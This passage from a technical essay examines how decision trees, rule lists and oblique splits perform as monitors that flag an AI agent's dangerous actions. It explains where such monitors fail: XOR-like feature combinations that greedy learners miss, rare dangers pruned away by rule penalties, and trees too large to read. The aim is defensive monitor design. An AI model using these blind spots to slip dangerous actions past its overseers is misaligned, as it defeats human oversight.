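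The number of leaves limits how many points a tree can collect. Signs that a path never tests are as likely to be present as absent, so on average they add nothing. After D tests, each with two equally likely results, the numbers of present and absent signs typically differ by about the square root of D. More precisely, the average number of points is at most the square root of the average number of tests, and a tree with L leaves uses at most log2 L tests on average. To average 3.44 points, log2 L must therefore be at least 3.44², or about 11.86, so the tree needs more than 3,700 leaves.

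The smallest tree that gets 1% of the cases wrong has between 3,700 and 705,432 leaves. The lower bound is probably far too low, since the same argument gives only about 13,000 leaves for an exact tree. The bound still grows exponentially with the number of signs. At 1% error, a tree for n signs needs at least 2^(0.35n) leaves, which is tens of billions for 101 signs.

Ignoring a few signs doesn't help much. A tree that uses only 19 of the 21 signs gets 8.8% of cases wrong and still has 184,756 leaves. Diakonikolas and Servedio show that a condition based on a weighted sum can be replaced, with few errors, by one that uses only some of the features, and that the number needed grows with the square of the average sensitivity. For "most of n signs", that square is proportional to n, so their theorem doesn't guarantee that fewer than n signs are enough.

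Letting the tree choose its tests at random doesn't help in the worst case either. *On the Quantum Black-Box Complexity of Majority* proves that such a tree must sometimes test all n signs if its error probability is at most 1/4 on every case. The proof uses cases right at the threshold, where a single sign decides the answer. It gives a lower bound on the number of tests on a path, not on the number of leaves.

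All these counts assume that every combination of signs is equally common, which isn't true of real warning signs. If each sign is rare, nearly every action has at most one or two of them, and a monitor that never raises an alarm is almost always right. The error rate is then a poor measure of a monitor, and the number of dangerous cases it misses matters more than its total number of errors.

### How many cases each leaf needs

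A learning algorithm estimates each leaf's label from the training cases that fall into it, so a tree with more leaves has fewer cases per leaf. Suppose a team has labelled 1,000 of the company agent's actions, spread evenly over the square. Each of the six alarm leaves in the 13-leaf staircase holds about 21 of these actions, while each of the 62 alarm leaves in the 125-leaf staircase holds about two. If reviewers get one label in ten wrong, the majority of 21 labels is almost never wrong, but a leaf with a single action is mislabelled one time in ten.

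Statisticians have studied this trade-off mainly for regression, where the tree predicts a number, such as a danger score, and each leaf outputs the average of its training cases. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, prove that with N training cases and L leaves, the expected squared error is at least

(average variance of the true value within a leaf) + L·σ²/(2N)

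where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training values. More leaves reduce the variation within each leaf but increase the noise term in direct proportion.

Suppose the true value is a sum of s terms, each of which depends on one feature. If the leaves divide the space into L equal boxes, each side has a length of about L^(−1/s), and the variance within a leaf is about L^(−2/s). The noise term is about L/N. The two are equal when L is about N^(s/(s+2)), which gives a squared error of about

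N^(−2/(s+2))

Tan and colleagues prove that no tree of single-feature splits can improve on this rate, even if someone who already knows the true function chooses the splits. The squared error of methods designed for additive functions can shrink much faster, as N^(−2/3) once N is large, however many terms the sum has.

| Features that matter | Data needed to halve the error: tree | Data needed to halve the error: additive method |
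|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
| 10 | 64 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
| 20 | 2,048 times as much | 2.8 times as much |

The theorem assumes that the terms of the sum are smooth, that s of them have a slope that stays away from zero over some interval, and that cases occur throughout the region where this holds. It also assumes an "honest" tree, which uses one sample to choose its splits and a separate one to compute the averages. Finally, each leaf must be large enough that it is expected to hold at least one training case.

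The bound holds even for the best possible splits, so greedy learning isn't the cause. Tan and colleagues blame the averaging within leaves. In a sum, raising x1 by 0.1 has the same effect whatever the other features are, but a tree has to learn that effect again in every leaf, using only the cases in that leaf.

The simulations used 50 features, of which 10 or 20 mattered. Honest trees grown with CART came close to the theoretical rate, although CART isn't guaranteed to find good splits. Ordinary CART, which uses the same cases for splits and averages, had larger errors, but they shrank at a similar rate. Random forests, which average many varied trees, improved markedly faster with more data, but still more slowly than the best rate for additive functions. The theoretical bound has a different form for yes/no features, because a finite tree can then represent the sum exactly.

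### Whether oblique splits need less data

*Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests* (O'Reilly, 2024) compares single-feature and oblique splits within one family of trees. A Mondrian tree splits the feature space into boxes at random, without using the training values. Each box splits after a random time, which tends to be shorter for larger boxes, at a random point along a randomly chosen feature. The process repeats in both parts until a fixed total time, the lifetime λ, runs out. The designer can give each feature a weight ωi, so that the tree splits more often on the features that matter more.

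Her lower bound concerns a true value that is a weighted sum of all d features, with no weight equal to zero and the cases spread evenly over a cube. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the squared error of a single tree is at least

a1²/(λω1)² + … + ad²/(λωd)² + λ^d·ω1·ω2·…·ωd/N

Here the a's are the weights in the true sum. The tree has to split finely along every feature to make the first d terms small, but the last term grows with the number of leaves. Using more of the splits on one feature leaves the boxes too long in another direction. Whatever the weights, the error shrinks no faster than N^(−2/(d+2)), the same rate that Tan and colleagues found when all d features matter. This is also the best rate any method can guarantee for functions known only to have a limited slope, so the tree doesn't benefit from the true function being so simple.

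Oblique Mondrian trees can learn from less data when the target is a ridge function, whose value depends only on s weighted sums of the features. O'Reilly shows that if the tree splits along directions close enough to those sums, its error shrinks as N^(−2/(s+2)) for functions with a limited slope. With ten features and a single relevant sum, halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data, compared with 64 times for a tree of single-feature splits. To achieve this rate, the directions must become more accurate as the data grow, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/(s+2)). Less accurate directions still bring some improvement, as long as their error tends to zero. O'Reilly assumes that some other method supplies the directions, so her result covers the benefit of good oblique splits but not the difficulty of finding them.

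*Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries* (Cattaneo, Chandak and Klusowski, 2023) studies trees grown from data as in CART, except that each split may use a weighted sum of features. The true function can be a sum of many ridge functions, a class that includes neural networks with one hidden layer. If the search often enough finds a split reasonably close to the best one, and the noise has no extreme outliers, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/log N, where N is the number of cases. This guarantee is weak, because a team with 1,000 cases would need a million to halve 1/log N.

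Cattaneo and colleagues prove a much faster rate under stronger conditions. Each split has to be the best possible one, which is computationally hard to find. No leaf may hold far more than its share of the cases. The true function also has to vary little enough within the leaves, taken together, and a number q greater than 2 expresses how strict this condition is. With p features and bounded values, the squared error then shrinks as

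((p/N)·log N)^(2/(2+q))

If q is close to 2, this nearly matches a known rate for neural networks. If q is as large as p, the exponent is 2/(p+2), the same as in the lower bounds for single-feature trees, so the advantage disappears. Cattaneo and colleagues expect q to be at most p for smooth functions, but they don't show that it is small in general. It is also unclear whether 1/log N is the true rate without the extra conditions or just the best rate their proof can establish.

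### From predicted numbers to alarms

All three papers concern regression, while a monitor usually has to choose between two labels. Cattaneo and colleagues explain that their guarantees also hold for yes/no labels if the probability of danger is a suitable sum of ridge functions. This is because the Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a leaf is, is equivalent to squared error for such labels. The company agent example meets the condition because the probability depends only on x1 + x2 and jumps once, from 0 to 1.

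The lower bounds for single-feature trees don't apply to the example. The danger score x1 + x2 is smooth and additive, as Tan and colleagues require, but the label "dangerous" is neither. A tree needs small leaves everywhere to predict the score, but only along the boundary to predict the label.

When all the labels are correct, the data such a tree needs grow roughly as (1/error)^d. To place the staircase within a distance w of the boundary, the learner needs training cases in small boxes with sides of about w all along the boundary. The error is then about w, and N has to be about (1/w)^d because each box holds a fraction of about w^d of the cases. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data with two features and about a thousand times as much with ten. A single oblique test has only d weights and a threshold to estimate, and the data it needs grow roughly in proportion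 to 1/error. Halving its error takes about twice as much data, whatever the number of features.

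## Why learning algorithms overlook combinations of features

A tree with four leaves can express "exactly one of a and b", but training on examples of this condition may produce a very different tree, because most learning algorithms examine only a few of the enormous number of possible trees. When a trained monitor misses a combination, a team can check whether any tree of the permitted size could have caught it. If not, the team needs a larger tree or a different kind of test. Otherwise, it needs a better search or better data.

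### How a greedy learner scores a split

ID3, C4.5 and CART grow a tree from the root down and choose each split by how well it separates the labels. They measure this with an impurity function G(p), where p is the share of dangerous cases in a group. G is 0 when all the cases in a group have the same label, and 1 when half of them are dangerous. ID3 and C4.5 use entropy,

G(p) = −p·log2 p − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)

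and CART uses the Gini impurity, which is 4p(1 − p) on this scale. The gain of a split is the impurity before the split minus the average impurity after it:

gain = G(p) − [w0·G(p0) + w1·G(p1)]

Here w0 and w1 are the shares of cases that go each way, and p0 and p1 are the shares of dangerous cases in each group. With entropy, this quantity is the information gain, measured in bits.

In Quinlan's data on 14 Saturday mornings, the outlook has an information gain of 0.247 bits and the wind only 0.048, so ID3 puts the outlook at the root. Among the five rainy mornings, the wind then has a gain of 0.971 bits, which removes all the remaining impurity. Greedy learning finds this interaction because the outlook is informative by itself, and splitting on it separates out the rainy mornings, where the wind matters.

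A simple conjunction is also easy to find. Suppose a case is dangerous when a and b are both 1, and that the two features are independent and each is 1 in half of all cases. Then a quarter of the cases are dangerous, and the impurity is 0.811 bits. Splitting on a produces one group with no dangerous cases and another in which half are dangerous, so the average impurity falls to 0.5 bits. The gain is 0.311 bits, and a second split on b completes the tree.

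### Why XOR has no gain

If the danger is XOR of the same two features, half of all cases are dangerous and the impurity starts at 1. Where a is 1, a case is dangerous if b is 0, which is true half the time. Where a is 0, a case is dangerous if b is 1, which is also true half the time. The gain from splitting on a is therefore

1 − [½·1 + ½·1] = 0

and the gain from splitting on b is zero too. Changing the impurity function doesn't help, because the share of dangerous cases stays at 50% in every group. After a split on a, however, b has a gain of 1 bit on both branches. All of the gain comes from the second split, and a greedy learner doesn't look that far ahead.

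*Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where a and b are two of n independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. All n features have zero gain, so the learner has no basis for choosing a or b over the irrelevant ones. It may build a tree with on the order of 2^n leaves before it does any better than guessing.

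The size of the tree depends on how the learner breaks ties. With 20 features, a learner that always splits on the irrelevant ones first ends up with 1,048,576 leaves. One that breaks ties at random still needs about 22,000 leaves on average, and this number nearly doubles with each additional feature.

A team would probably never see such a tree. Many programs stop when no split has a worthwhile gain, so the result would be a single leaf that is wrong half the time. In real data, chance also keeps the measured gains from being exactly zero. In a sample of 1,000 cases, an irrelevant yes/no feature has an average gain of about 0.0007 bits. The two relevant features have similar gains, so the choice of first split is close to random.

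Perfectly balanced features are rare, so the problem is less severe in practice. If a and b are each 1 in 60% of cases, splitting on either has a gain of 0.028 bits, which is easy to detect in 1,000 cases. At 51%, the gain is 0.0003 bits, less than an irrelevant feature would have by chance in a sample of that size. Blanc and colleagues cite a proof by Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach that ID3 can efficiently learn conditions on a small number of features (about log n) when small random shifts in the features' frequencies break exact ties.

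### Scoring small groups of features

The remedy that Blanc and colleagues propose is to score each feature together with small groups of others. They write every feature and the label as +1 or −1. The product of two features is then +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so for XOR the product determines the label. The score of a feature is a sum over all groups S of up to d features that include it, and each group contributes

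(1 − δ)^|S| · (average of the label times the product of the features in S)²

where |S| is the number of features in the group. The constant δ lies between 0 and 1 and gives larger groups less weight. For XOR, a and b each score (1 − δ)² and all other features score zero. The learner therefore splits on a or b first, then on the other, and stops at four leaves.

Their guarantee applies to any condition on independent, balanced yes/no features. Suppose the best tree with s leaves has an error rate of opt. For any chosen ε, their algorithm builds a tree whose error is at most a constant times opt, plus ε. Leaving out constants and smaller factors in the exponents, the size of the tree and the running time are

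size: s^((log s)²/ε²)

time: (n·s)^((log s)²/ε²)

If s and ε are fixed, the running time grows as a power of n instead of as 2^n. But for a four-leaf tree and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 400, ignoring constants. The theorem proves that top-down learning can have a guarantee for every condition, but nobody could run the algorithm with these settings.

Checking only pairs of features is practical, because a hundred features have 4,950 pairs, and it is enough to detect XOR. It isn't enough if a case is dangerous when an odd number of three warning signs are present, because no pair of signs is then correlated with the label. A hundred features have 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four, so checking larger groups takes much more computation with each feature added.

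### Conditions in which warning signs never cancel

Greedy learners can also build trees much larger than necessary for conditions that may seem less artificial than XOR. In many monitoring problems, an additional warning sign never makes an action safer. Such conditions are called monotone, and XOR is not one of them. Fiat and Pechyony conjectured in 2004 that greedy learners build trees of nearly minimal size for every monotone condition, but *Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) proved this wrong.

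One learner splits on influence, which is the probability that the label changes when one feature changes and all others stay the same. For the XOR of a and b, those two features have an influence of 1 and every other feature has zero, so this learner finds the four-leaf tree immediately. But influence is hard to estimate from ordinary logs, which rarely contain two actions that differ in only one feature. A team would have to ask reviewers whether a given action would still be dangerous if, say, its destination were inside the company.

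Even with exact influences, the learner sometimes builds a much larger tree than necessary. If a tree with s leaves can express the condition exactly, the learner reaches an error of ε with at most about s^(log(s/ε)·log(1/ε)) leaves, and for some conditions it needs about s^(log s) leaves. If the learner must get every case right, its tree is exponentially larger than the smallest correct tree for some conditions.

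For monotone conditions with balanced and independent features, the feature with the highest influence also has the highest gain, so the results carry over to ID3, C4.5 and CART. For some monotone conditions, all three need a tree much larger than any fixed power of s to reach a given error, though the proven lower bound grows quite slowly.

In practice, there may be no small tree that fits the danger exactly. In *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2020) compare the greedy tree with the best tree of s leaves, which may itself make mistakes. For a monotone condition, a greedy tree with about s^((log s)/ε²) leaves has an error rate at most ε higher than the best tree's. They also give monotone conditions for which the best tree with s leaves is wrong on at most 1% of cases, while a greedy tree with about s^(log s) leaves is still wrong on 49%.

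| Condition | Splits chosen by | Leaves that are always enough | Leaves that are sometimes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with an exact tree of s leaves | influence | s^(log(s/ε)·log(1/ε)) | s^(log s) |
| Monotone, with an exact tree of s leaves | gain | s^(√(log s)/ε) | s^((log s)^(1/4)) |
| Any monotone condition, compared with the best tree of s leaves | gain | s^((log s)/ε²) | s^(log s) |

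The table leaves out constants and smaller factors, so its formulas show how tree size grows but can't predict the size of a particular tree. The lower bounds come from specially constructed conditions, and a real danger may be much easier to learn. The upper bounds assume the features are independent, which warning signs usually aren't. The 2020 paper extends its upper bound to numerical features with unequal frequencies, as long as they are independent and the best tree is balanced.

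Greedy learning does build the smallest exact tree for two families of conditions, weighted sums of yes/no features and "or"s of conjunctions in which no feature appears twice. Blanc and colleagues credit the proof to Fiat and Pechyony. For example, greedy learning finds the smallest tree for "(a and b) or (c and d)" and for "most of 21 warning signs", although even the smallest tree for the warning signs is far too large to read.

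### How CORELS searches for a rule list

Rule-list learners usually collect a pool of candidate conditions, such as "age 18 to 20 and male", then choose and order some of them. They score each conjunction in the pool as a whole, so its parts don't have to look useful separately. XOR is easy to learn if the pool contains "a and not b" and "b and not a".

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) is a program that finds the best list for a given pool. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, define the best list as the one with the lowest value of

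(share of training cases misclassified) + λ·K

where K is the number of rules, not counting the final "otherwise". The constant λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.005, an additional rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases to be worth including.

The program starts from an empty list and adds one rule at a time. After each addition, it adds up the mistakes on cases the rules have already decided and the penalty for those rules. Later rules can't change these decisions, so no continuation of the list can have a lower total. If this total is at least as high as that of the best complete list found so far, the program discards the partial list and all its continuations.

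Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of cases, for a penalized error of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.35. A partial list with two rules that has already misclassified 34.5% has a penalized error of at least 0.355, so the program can discard it without trying any third rule. The program also keeps only the best order of each set of rules, and it accounts for the errors that every list must make on cases with identical features but opposite labels. When no partial lists remain, the best list found is certain to be optimal.

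Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on records from Broward County, Florida, where courts had used COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. The data covered 6,907 people, of whom 46% faced a new charge within two years. The pool held about 122 conditions with at most two tests each. With λ = 0.005, a typical result was:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
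- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The lists averaged 66.5% accuracy on cases held back from training, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, which uses more than 130 questions. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. Eight other learning methods, including random forests, did about as well as the lists. The rules that combine age with sex or prior offences show that a short list can use combinations, at least when the pool contains them.

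The proof of optimality covers only the training cases, the chosen λ and the conditions in the pool. A list that uses conditions outside the pool may be better. CORELS also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which few monitor operators would accept.

### Other rule learners

Bayesian rule lists, which Letham and colleagues introduced in 2015, also draw their conditions from a pool. The method assigns a higher prior probability to short lists with short conditions, then samples lists according to both this prior probability and how well they fit the data. Angelino and colleagues consider such methods better at escaping poor solutions than similar methods for trees, because there are fewer lists than trees to explore. But the sampling doesn't establish how close the result is to the best possible list.

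Interpretable decision sets (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) are unordered collections of rules, so a person can read each rule by itself. The learner picks rules from a pool, balancing accuracy against the number of rules, their length and their overlap.

Anchors, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), explains individual predictions made by another model. It looks for a conjunction of feature tests that keeps the prediction almost constant when other features change. The search adds one test at a time and keeps the most promising candidates at each step. If the model computes XOR of two balanced features, testing either feature alone doesn't make the prediction more stable, so the search can discard both tests before it tries them together.

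### What the pool of candidates leaves out

A pool can't contain every conjunction. With 100 yes/no features, there are 19,800 conjunctions of two tests, about 1.3 million of three and about 63 million of four. CORELS is meant for pools of about 1,000, so its users have to keep conditions short. Angelino and colleagues used conditions with at most two tests in their experiments on the Florida data, and only one test in those on police data about whether a search would find a weapon.

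The effect of capping the number of tests per rule depends on the form of the monitor. In a rule list, earlier rules can supply the missing tests, so one test per rule is enough to express "a and b and c". If each rule can raise an alarm independently, a set of rules with at most two tests each cannot express that condition. The rule "a and b" would catch every dangerous case, but half of its alarms would be false if the features are independent and each is present half the time. Even a rule list cannot express "an odd number of three signs are present" with two tests per rule, because the answer always depends on the third sign as well.

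Most learners also require a minimum number of supporting cases. In CORELS, this requirement follows from the penalty λ for each rule. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a share λ of the training cases. Otherwise, deleting the rule would reduce the penalty by more than it increased the error. CORELS uses this bound to remove rare conditions from the pool before the search begins.

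Suppose a team has logged 100,000 actions of the company agent. Confidential data appears in 2% of them and a new destination in 5%, independently of each other, and an action is dangerous when both are present. This gives 100 dangerous actions, or 0.1% of the total. The rule "if the data is confidential and the destination is new, alarm" makes no mistakes. At λ = 0.005, the costs are:

| List | Share misclassified | Price of the rules | Total cost |
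|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, never alarm | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| The correct rule | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

CORELS would return the empty rule list and a proof that it is optimal. The monitor would be 99.9% accurate but never raise an alarm.

A greedy tree learner without such a penalty can find the 100 dangerous actions. Splitting on confidential data reduces impurity by 0.0057 bits, about half of the total, and then splitting on the destination isolates those actions exactly. But the learner would also miss them if it were set to require at least 1,000 cases in every leaf.

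The team could set λ below 0.001, so that the correct rule reduces error by more than its penalty. This can slow the search. On a smaller set of the police data, Angelino and colleagues needed 70 seconds at λ = 0.01 and about 27 minutes at λ = 0.0025. In the company agent example, the search would probably stay short, because an optimal list's error plus penalties can't exceed the empty list's error. At λ = 0.0005, an optimal list can therefore have at most two rules.

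Another option is to give misses more weight. If a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the empty list has a loss of 0.1 and the correct rule is clearly better. Angelino and colleagues mention that CORELS could weight the two classes differently, but they didn't implement this. For the police data, where searches found weapons in only 3% to 5% of cases, they resampled the training cases to correct the imbalance. A team that resamples has to do so before it removes rare conditions, because removing them first may eliminate the correct rule.

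Neither option adds any evidence. Algorithms require a minimum support because a few cases can agree on many features by chance. If the log contained only three dangerous actions, all three would share the same value on about 25 of 100 irrelevant, balanced yes/no features, and many wrong rules would fit them perfectly. With ten, the expected number falls to 0.2. If a danger is too rare to supply that many examples, a person who understands it may have to write the rule by hand.

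### Optimal trees

Finding the tree that makes the fewest training errors within a size limit is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every data set. Two papers from 2025 make this search feasible in more cases for trees of single-feature splits.

*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) presents ConTree, an algorithm that finds optimal trees for numerical features. Earlier methods mostly stopped at a depth of three, or reduced each feature to a few coarse ranges. ConTree tries thresholds between the observed values but skips most of them. Moving a threshold past k training cases can't remove more than k errors, so if the best tree with a given threshold makes 12 more errors than the best tree found so far, ConTree can skip every threshold within 12 cases of it. It can find optimal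 trees of depth four in reasonable time, and at the same size limit its trees are on average 5% more accurate on new cases than CART's.

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, observe that greedy choices are most harmful near the root. Their program, SPLIT, searches all combinations of splits down to a chosen depth and scores each combination by the greedy trees that would grow below it. It can then replace those greedy subtrees with optimal ones. Babbar and colleagues report that SPLIT is over 100 times faster than the best methods for finding optimal trees, with almost no loss in performance.

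One level of full search is enough to learn the XOR of two features, a and b. The program tries a at the root, and the greedy learner then finds b on both branches. The rule "an odd number of three signs are present" requires two levels, because after the first split neither of the two remaining signs has any gain on its own. The user therefore has to choose a search depth to fit combinations that nobody has identified yet.

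On typical data sets, greedy learning loses less accuracy than the XOR example might suggest. Babbar and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to 10 points more accurate on some data sets. But average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tree detects rare dangers. In the log of 100,000 actions, one percentage point is 1,000 actions, ten times the number of dangerous ones.

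Optimal search avoids the errors caused by greedy search, but it doesn't reduce the size of the tree required. In the company agent example with the boundary x1 + x2 = 1.5, a tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves, so even the best one mislabels at least 0.78% of actions. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 125 leaves, which requires a depth of at least seven.

A penalty on each leaf, which SPLIT also uses, favours small trees even more. With a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, the best possible tree for this boundary is the five-leaf staircase from the previous section, which misses 12% of the dangerous actions. The penalty would have to fall to 0.000008 before the 125-leaf tree became the best choice.

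## Splits on several features at once, and what they cost in readability

An oblique test expresses the boundary x1 + x2 = 1.5 exactly, while a tree of single-feature tests needs 125 leaves to get within 0.1% of it. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali pointed out in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* (2018) that most trees in practical use have single-feature tests even so. They suggested that this is because the usual methods for finding oblique splits often work badly, and because a test that weighs every feature is slower to compute and harder to read.

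### Searching for an oblique split

With n training cases and d numerical features, a learner has at most n·d different single-feature splits to compare, because moving a threshold changes nothing until it passes a case. Murthy and colleagues put the number of different oblique splits at up to

2^d · C(n, d)

With d features, any d cases determine a line or plane that runs through them, and tilting it slightly can put each of those cases on either side. For 1,000 of the company agent's actions, each scored on two features, this gives 2,000 single-feature splits and about two million oblique ones, which a computer can still check. With ten features, there are 10,000 single-feature splits and about 2.7 × 10^26 oblique ones.

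Heath proved in 1992 that finding the oblique split with the fewest errors is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from minimising the number of errors. If the learner instead minimises how far the misclassified cases lie from the line, measured along one feature, linear programming finds the best split efficiently. But the number of errors is usually what matters for a monitor, because a dangerous action it narrowly misses still goes undetected.

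The original CART of 1984 already had an option for oblique splits. It adjusted one weight at a time and often got stuck at a split that no single adjustment could improve. OC1 (Oblique Classifier 1), the program that Murthy and colleagues published in 1994, adds random moves to escape from such splits. At each node it works as follows:

1. Try all single-feature splits and start from the best one.
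2. Change one weight, or the threshold, to the value that gives the lowest impurity while the others stay fixed. Go through them in turn until no single change helps.
3. Change all the weights at once in a random direction, by whatever amount works best. If this lowers the impurity, go back to step 2. Give up after five failed jumps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from random starting positions, for 20 runs in total.
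5. Use the best oblique split found, unless the best single-feature split is at least as good.

(The five jumps and 20 runs are default settings.)

Step 2 is fast because the program searches for only one number at a time. Suppose the current test is x1 > 0.75, which is the same as x1 + 0·x2 > 0.75, and the program is searching for a better weight for x2. It computes the weight at which each action would cross the boundary: −1.5 for the salary records (0.9 and 0.1), −0.06 for the customer list (0.8 and 0.8) and 0.74 for the press release (0.05 and 0.95). An action raises an alarm if the weight is above that action's value. With n actions there are only n − 1 gaps between these values, so the program can try a weight in each gap.

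A weight of 0.34, halfway between the last two values, gives the same false alarm for the salary records as the old test. OC1 accepts a change like this, which makes the split neither better nor worse, with a probability that falls each time it accepts one. With the new weight, OC1 can then classify all three actions correctly by raising the threshold from 0.75 to 1.00.

OC1 doesn't look for oblique splits at nodes with fewer than 2d cases, since so few cases can't determine the weights. Its worst-case running time exceeds that of a single-feature learner only by a factor that grows as log n.

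### What OC1 achieved

The OC1 experiments are more than 30 years old, but one comparison from them is still useful. Murthy and colleagues ran OC1 with and without oblique splits, and also ran C4.5, on six data sets. Each entry gives the accuracy on cases held back from training and the average number of leaves.

| Data set | OC1 | OC1, single-feature splits only | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and galaxies, bright | 98.9%, 4.3 | 98.1%, 6.9 | 98.5%, 14.3 |
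| Stars and galaxies, dim | 95.0%, 13.0 | 94.0%, 29.3 | 93.3%, 77.9 |
| Breast cancer | 96.2%, 2.8 | 94.5%, 6.4 | 95.3%, 9.8 |
| Irises | 94.7%, 3.1 | 92.7%, 3.2 | 95.1%, 4.6 |
| Boston housing | 82.4%, 6.9 | 81.8%, 8.6 | 83.2%, 28.2 |
| Diabetes | 74.4%, 5.4 | 73.8%, 11.4 | 71.4%, 56.3 |

Oblique splits added between 0.6 and 2.0 percentage points of accuracy, and C4.5 was slightly ahead of OC1 on two of the six datasets. The difference in tree size is clearer. Murthy and colleagues highlight the dim stars, where C4.5 needed six times as many leaves as OC1. But OC1 with single-feature splits needed only 29 leaves, so much of that gap probably comes from other differences between the programs, such as how they prune.

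The search for an oblique split can be hard even when one split is enough. In an artificial data set of 2,000 cases with ten features, the label depended on whether the first five features had a smaller sum than the other five, so a tree needed only one oblique split and two leaves. OC1 without random jumps or restarts, which is very similar to the 1984 method, built trees that averaged 67 leaves and 89.8% accuracy. With up to 20 jumps and 20 restarts, its trees averaged 13.9 leaves and 97.2%. LMDT, an older program that trains a linear classifier at each node, averaged 2.2 leaves and 99.7%. But on data divided by four parallel slanted lines, LMDT built trees with 42 leaves, while OC1 came close to the minimum of five.

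Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali call OC1's practical improvement over the 1984 method marginal. The older results are consistent with this, at least for real data. OC1 was more accurate than the 1984 method on all six data sets, but the difference was more than two standard deviations only for the dim stars. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali also found that when a learner adjusts the weights one at a time, a single-feature tree often has a lower error on new cases than an oblique tree of similar size.

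### Repairing a finished tree

Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali's method, tree alternating optimization, starts from a complete tree and improves its tests without adding nodes. To improve one test, it takes all the training cases that reach the node and sends each down both branches. The test makes no difference to a case if both branches label it correctly or both label it incorrectly. For every other case, exactly one branch gives the right label, so the method looks for a test that sends as many of these cases as possible down the correct branch.

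This is an ordinary two-class problem. For single-feature tests, the program can solve it exactly by trying every split. For oblique tests, it uses a standard method for training linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, which finds a good but not necessarily optimal split. The program works from the leaves up to the root and repeats the pass until nothing improves. Nodes at the same depth never share cases, so it can treat them separately.

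The method can undo an early mistake, which greedy learning can't. Suppose a greedy learner trained on the XOR of a and b has put an irrelevant feature, c, at the root. The left branch has the rule "alarm if b" and the right branch has "alarm if not b". When the method reaches the root, the left branch is correct for every case where a is 0, and the right branch for every case where a is 1, so replacing c with a removes all the errors. But if both branches had the rule "alarm if b", they would give the same answer for every case, and replacing c wouldn't reduce the errors.

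No pass increases the number of training errors, but the final tree is not guaranteed to be close to the best possible one. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali report that the method improved significantly on CART on more than ten data sets, especially for oblique trees. The method can also penalise the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero and produces a sparse oblique tree, in which each test uses only a few features.

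### Controllers as a test case

Accuracy and size usually change together when a learner switches from single-feature to oblique splits, which makes the two kinds of split hard to compare. Trees that represent controllers avoid this problem. A controller is a program that decides what a machine should do in each state, for example whether a car should brake at a given speed and distance from the car ahead. Some tools construct controllers with a mathematical proof of safety, but they output tables that can have millions of rows. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that turns such a table into a tree.

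The tree has to reproduce the table exactly, since any error could invalidate the proof. With finitely many states, single-feature tests can always do this. All the trees for one controller therefore do the same thing and differ only in size. dtControl finds oblique splits by training linear classifiers that each separate the states with one label from all the others, then picking the classifier that leaves the lowest impurity. It can train them by logistic regression or as support vector machines (SVMs), or use an adapted version of OC1.

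The table gives the number of leaves for ten controllers. A dash means that the program didn't finish within three hours.

| Controller | States | Single-feature | Logistic regression | SVM | OC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole | 271 | 127 | 100 | 126 | 92 |
| 2D Thermal | 40,311 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 1,877 | 2,895 | – |
| cruise | 295,615 | 494 | 392 | 543 | 374 |
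| dcdc | 593,089 | 136 | 70 | 140 | 90 |
| 10D Thermal | 26,244 | 8,649 | 74 | 67 | 2,263 |
| truck_trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | – | – | – |
| traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 4,477 | – | – |
| vehicle | 48,018 | 6,619 | 5,195 | 6,592 | 4,886 |
| aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | 407,523 | – | – |

Oblique splits turn an unreadable tree into a small one only for 10D Thermal, a controller that heats a building with ten rooms. For the other controllers, logistic regression reduces the number of leaves by between 11% and 49%. This range excludes 2D Thermal, for which a second table in the same paper implies 14 leaves instead of 8. A tree with 407,523 leaves is no more readable than one with 456,929. For cruise and dcdc, the SVM trees are larger than the single-feature trees. The learner is still greedy, so a wider choice of splits doesn't guarantee a smaller tree.

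Giving the tree some freedom in its labels often saves far more. Many of these controllers permit several safe actions in the same state, and the trees in the table list all of them. If safety is the only requirement, one action per state is enough. At each node, dtControl can keep the permitted action that is most common among the states there, which makes it easier to find large groups of states with the same label. The ten-room controller then needs only four leaves with single-feature tests:

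- If room A is at or below 20.625 degrees, turn on the first heater.
- If room B is at or below 20.625 degrees, turn on the second heater.

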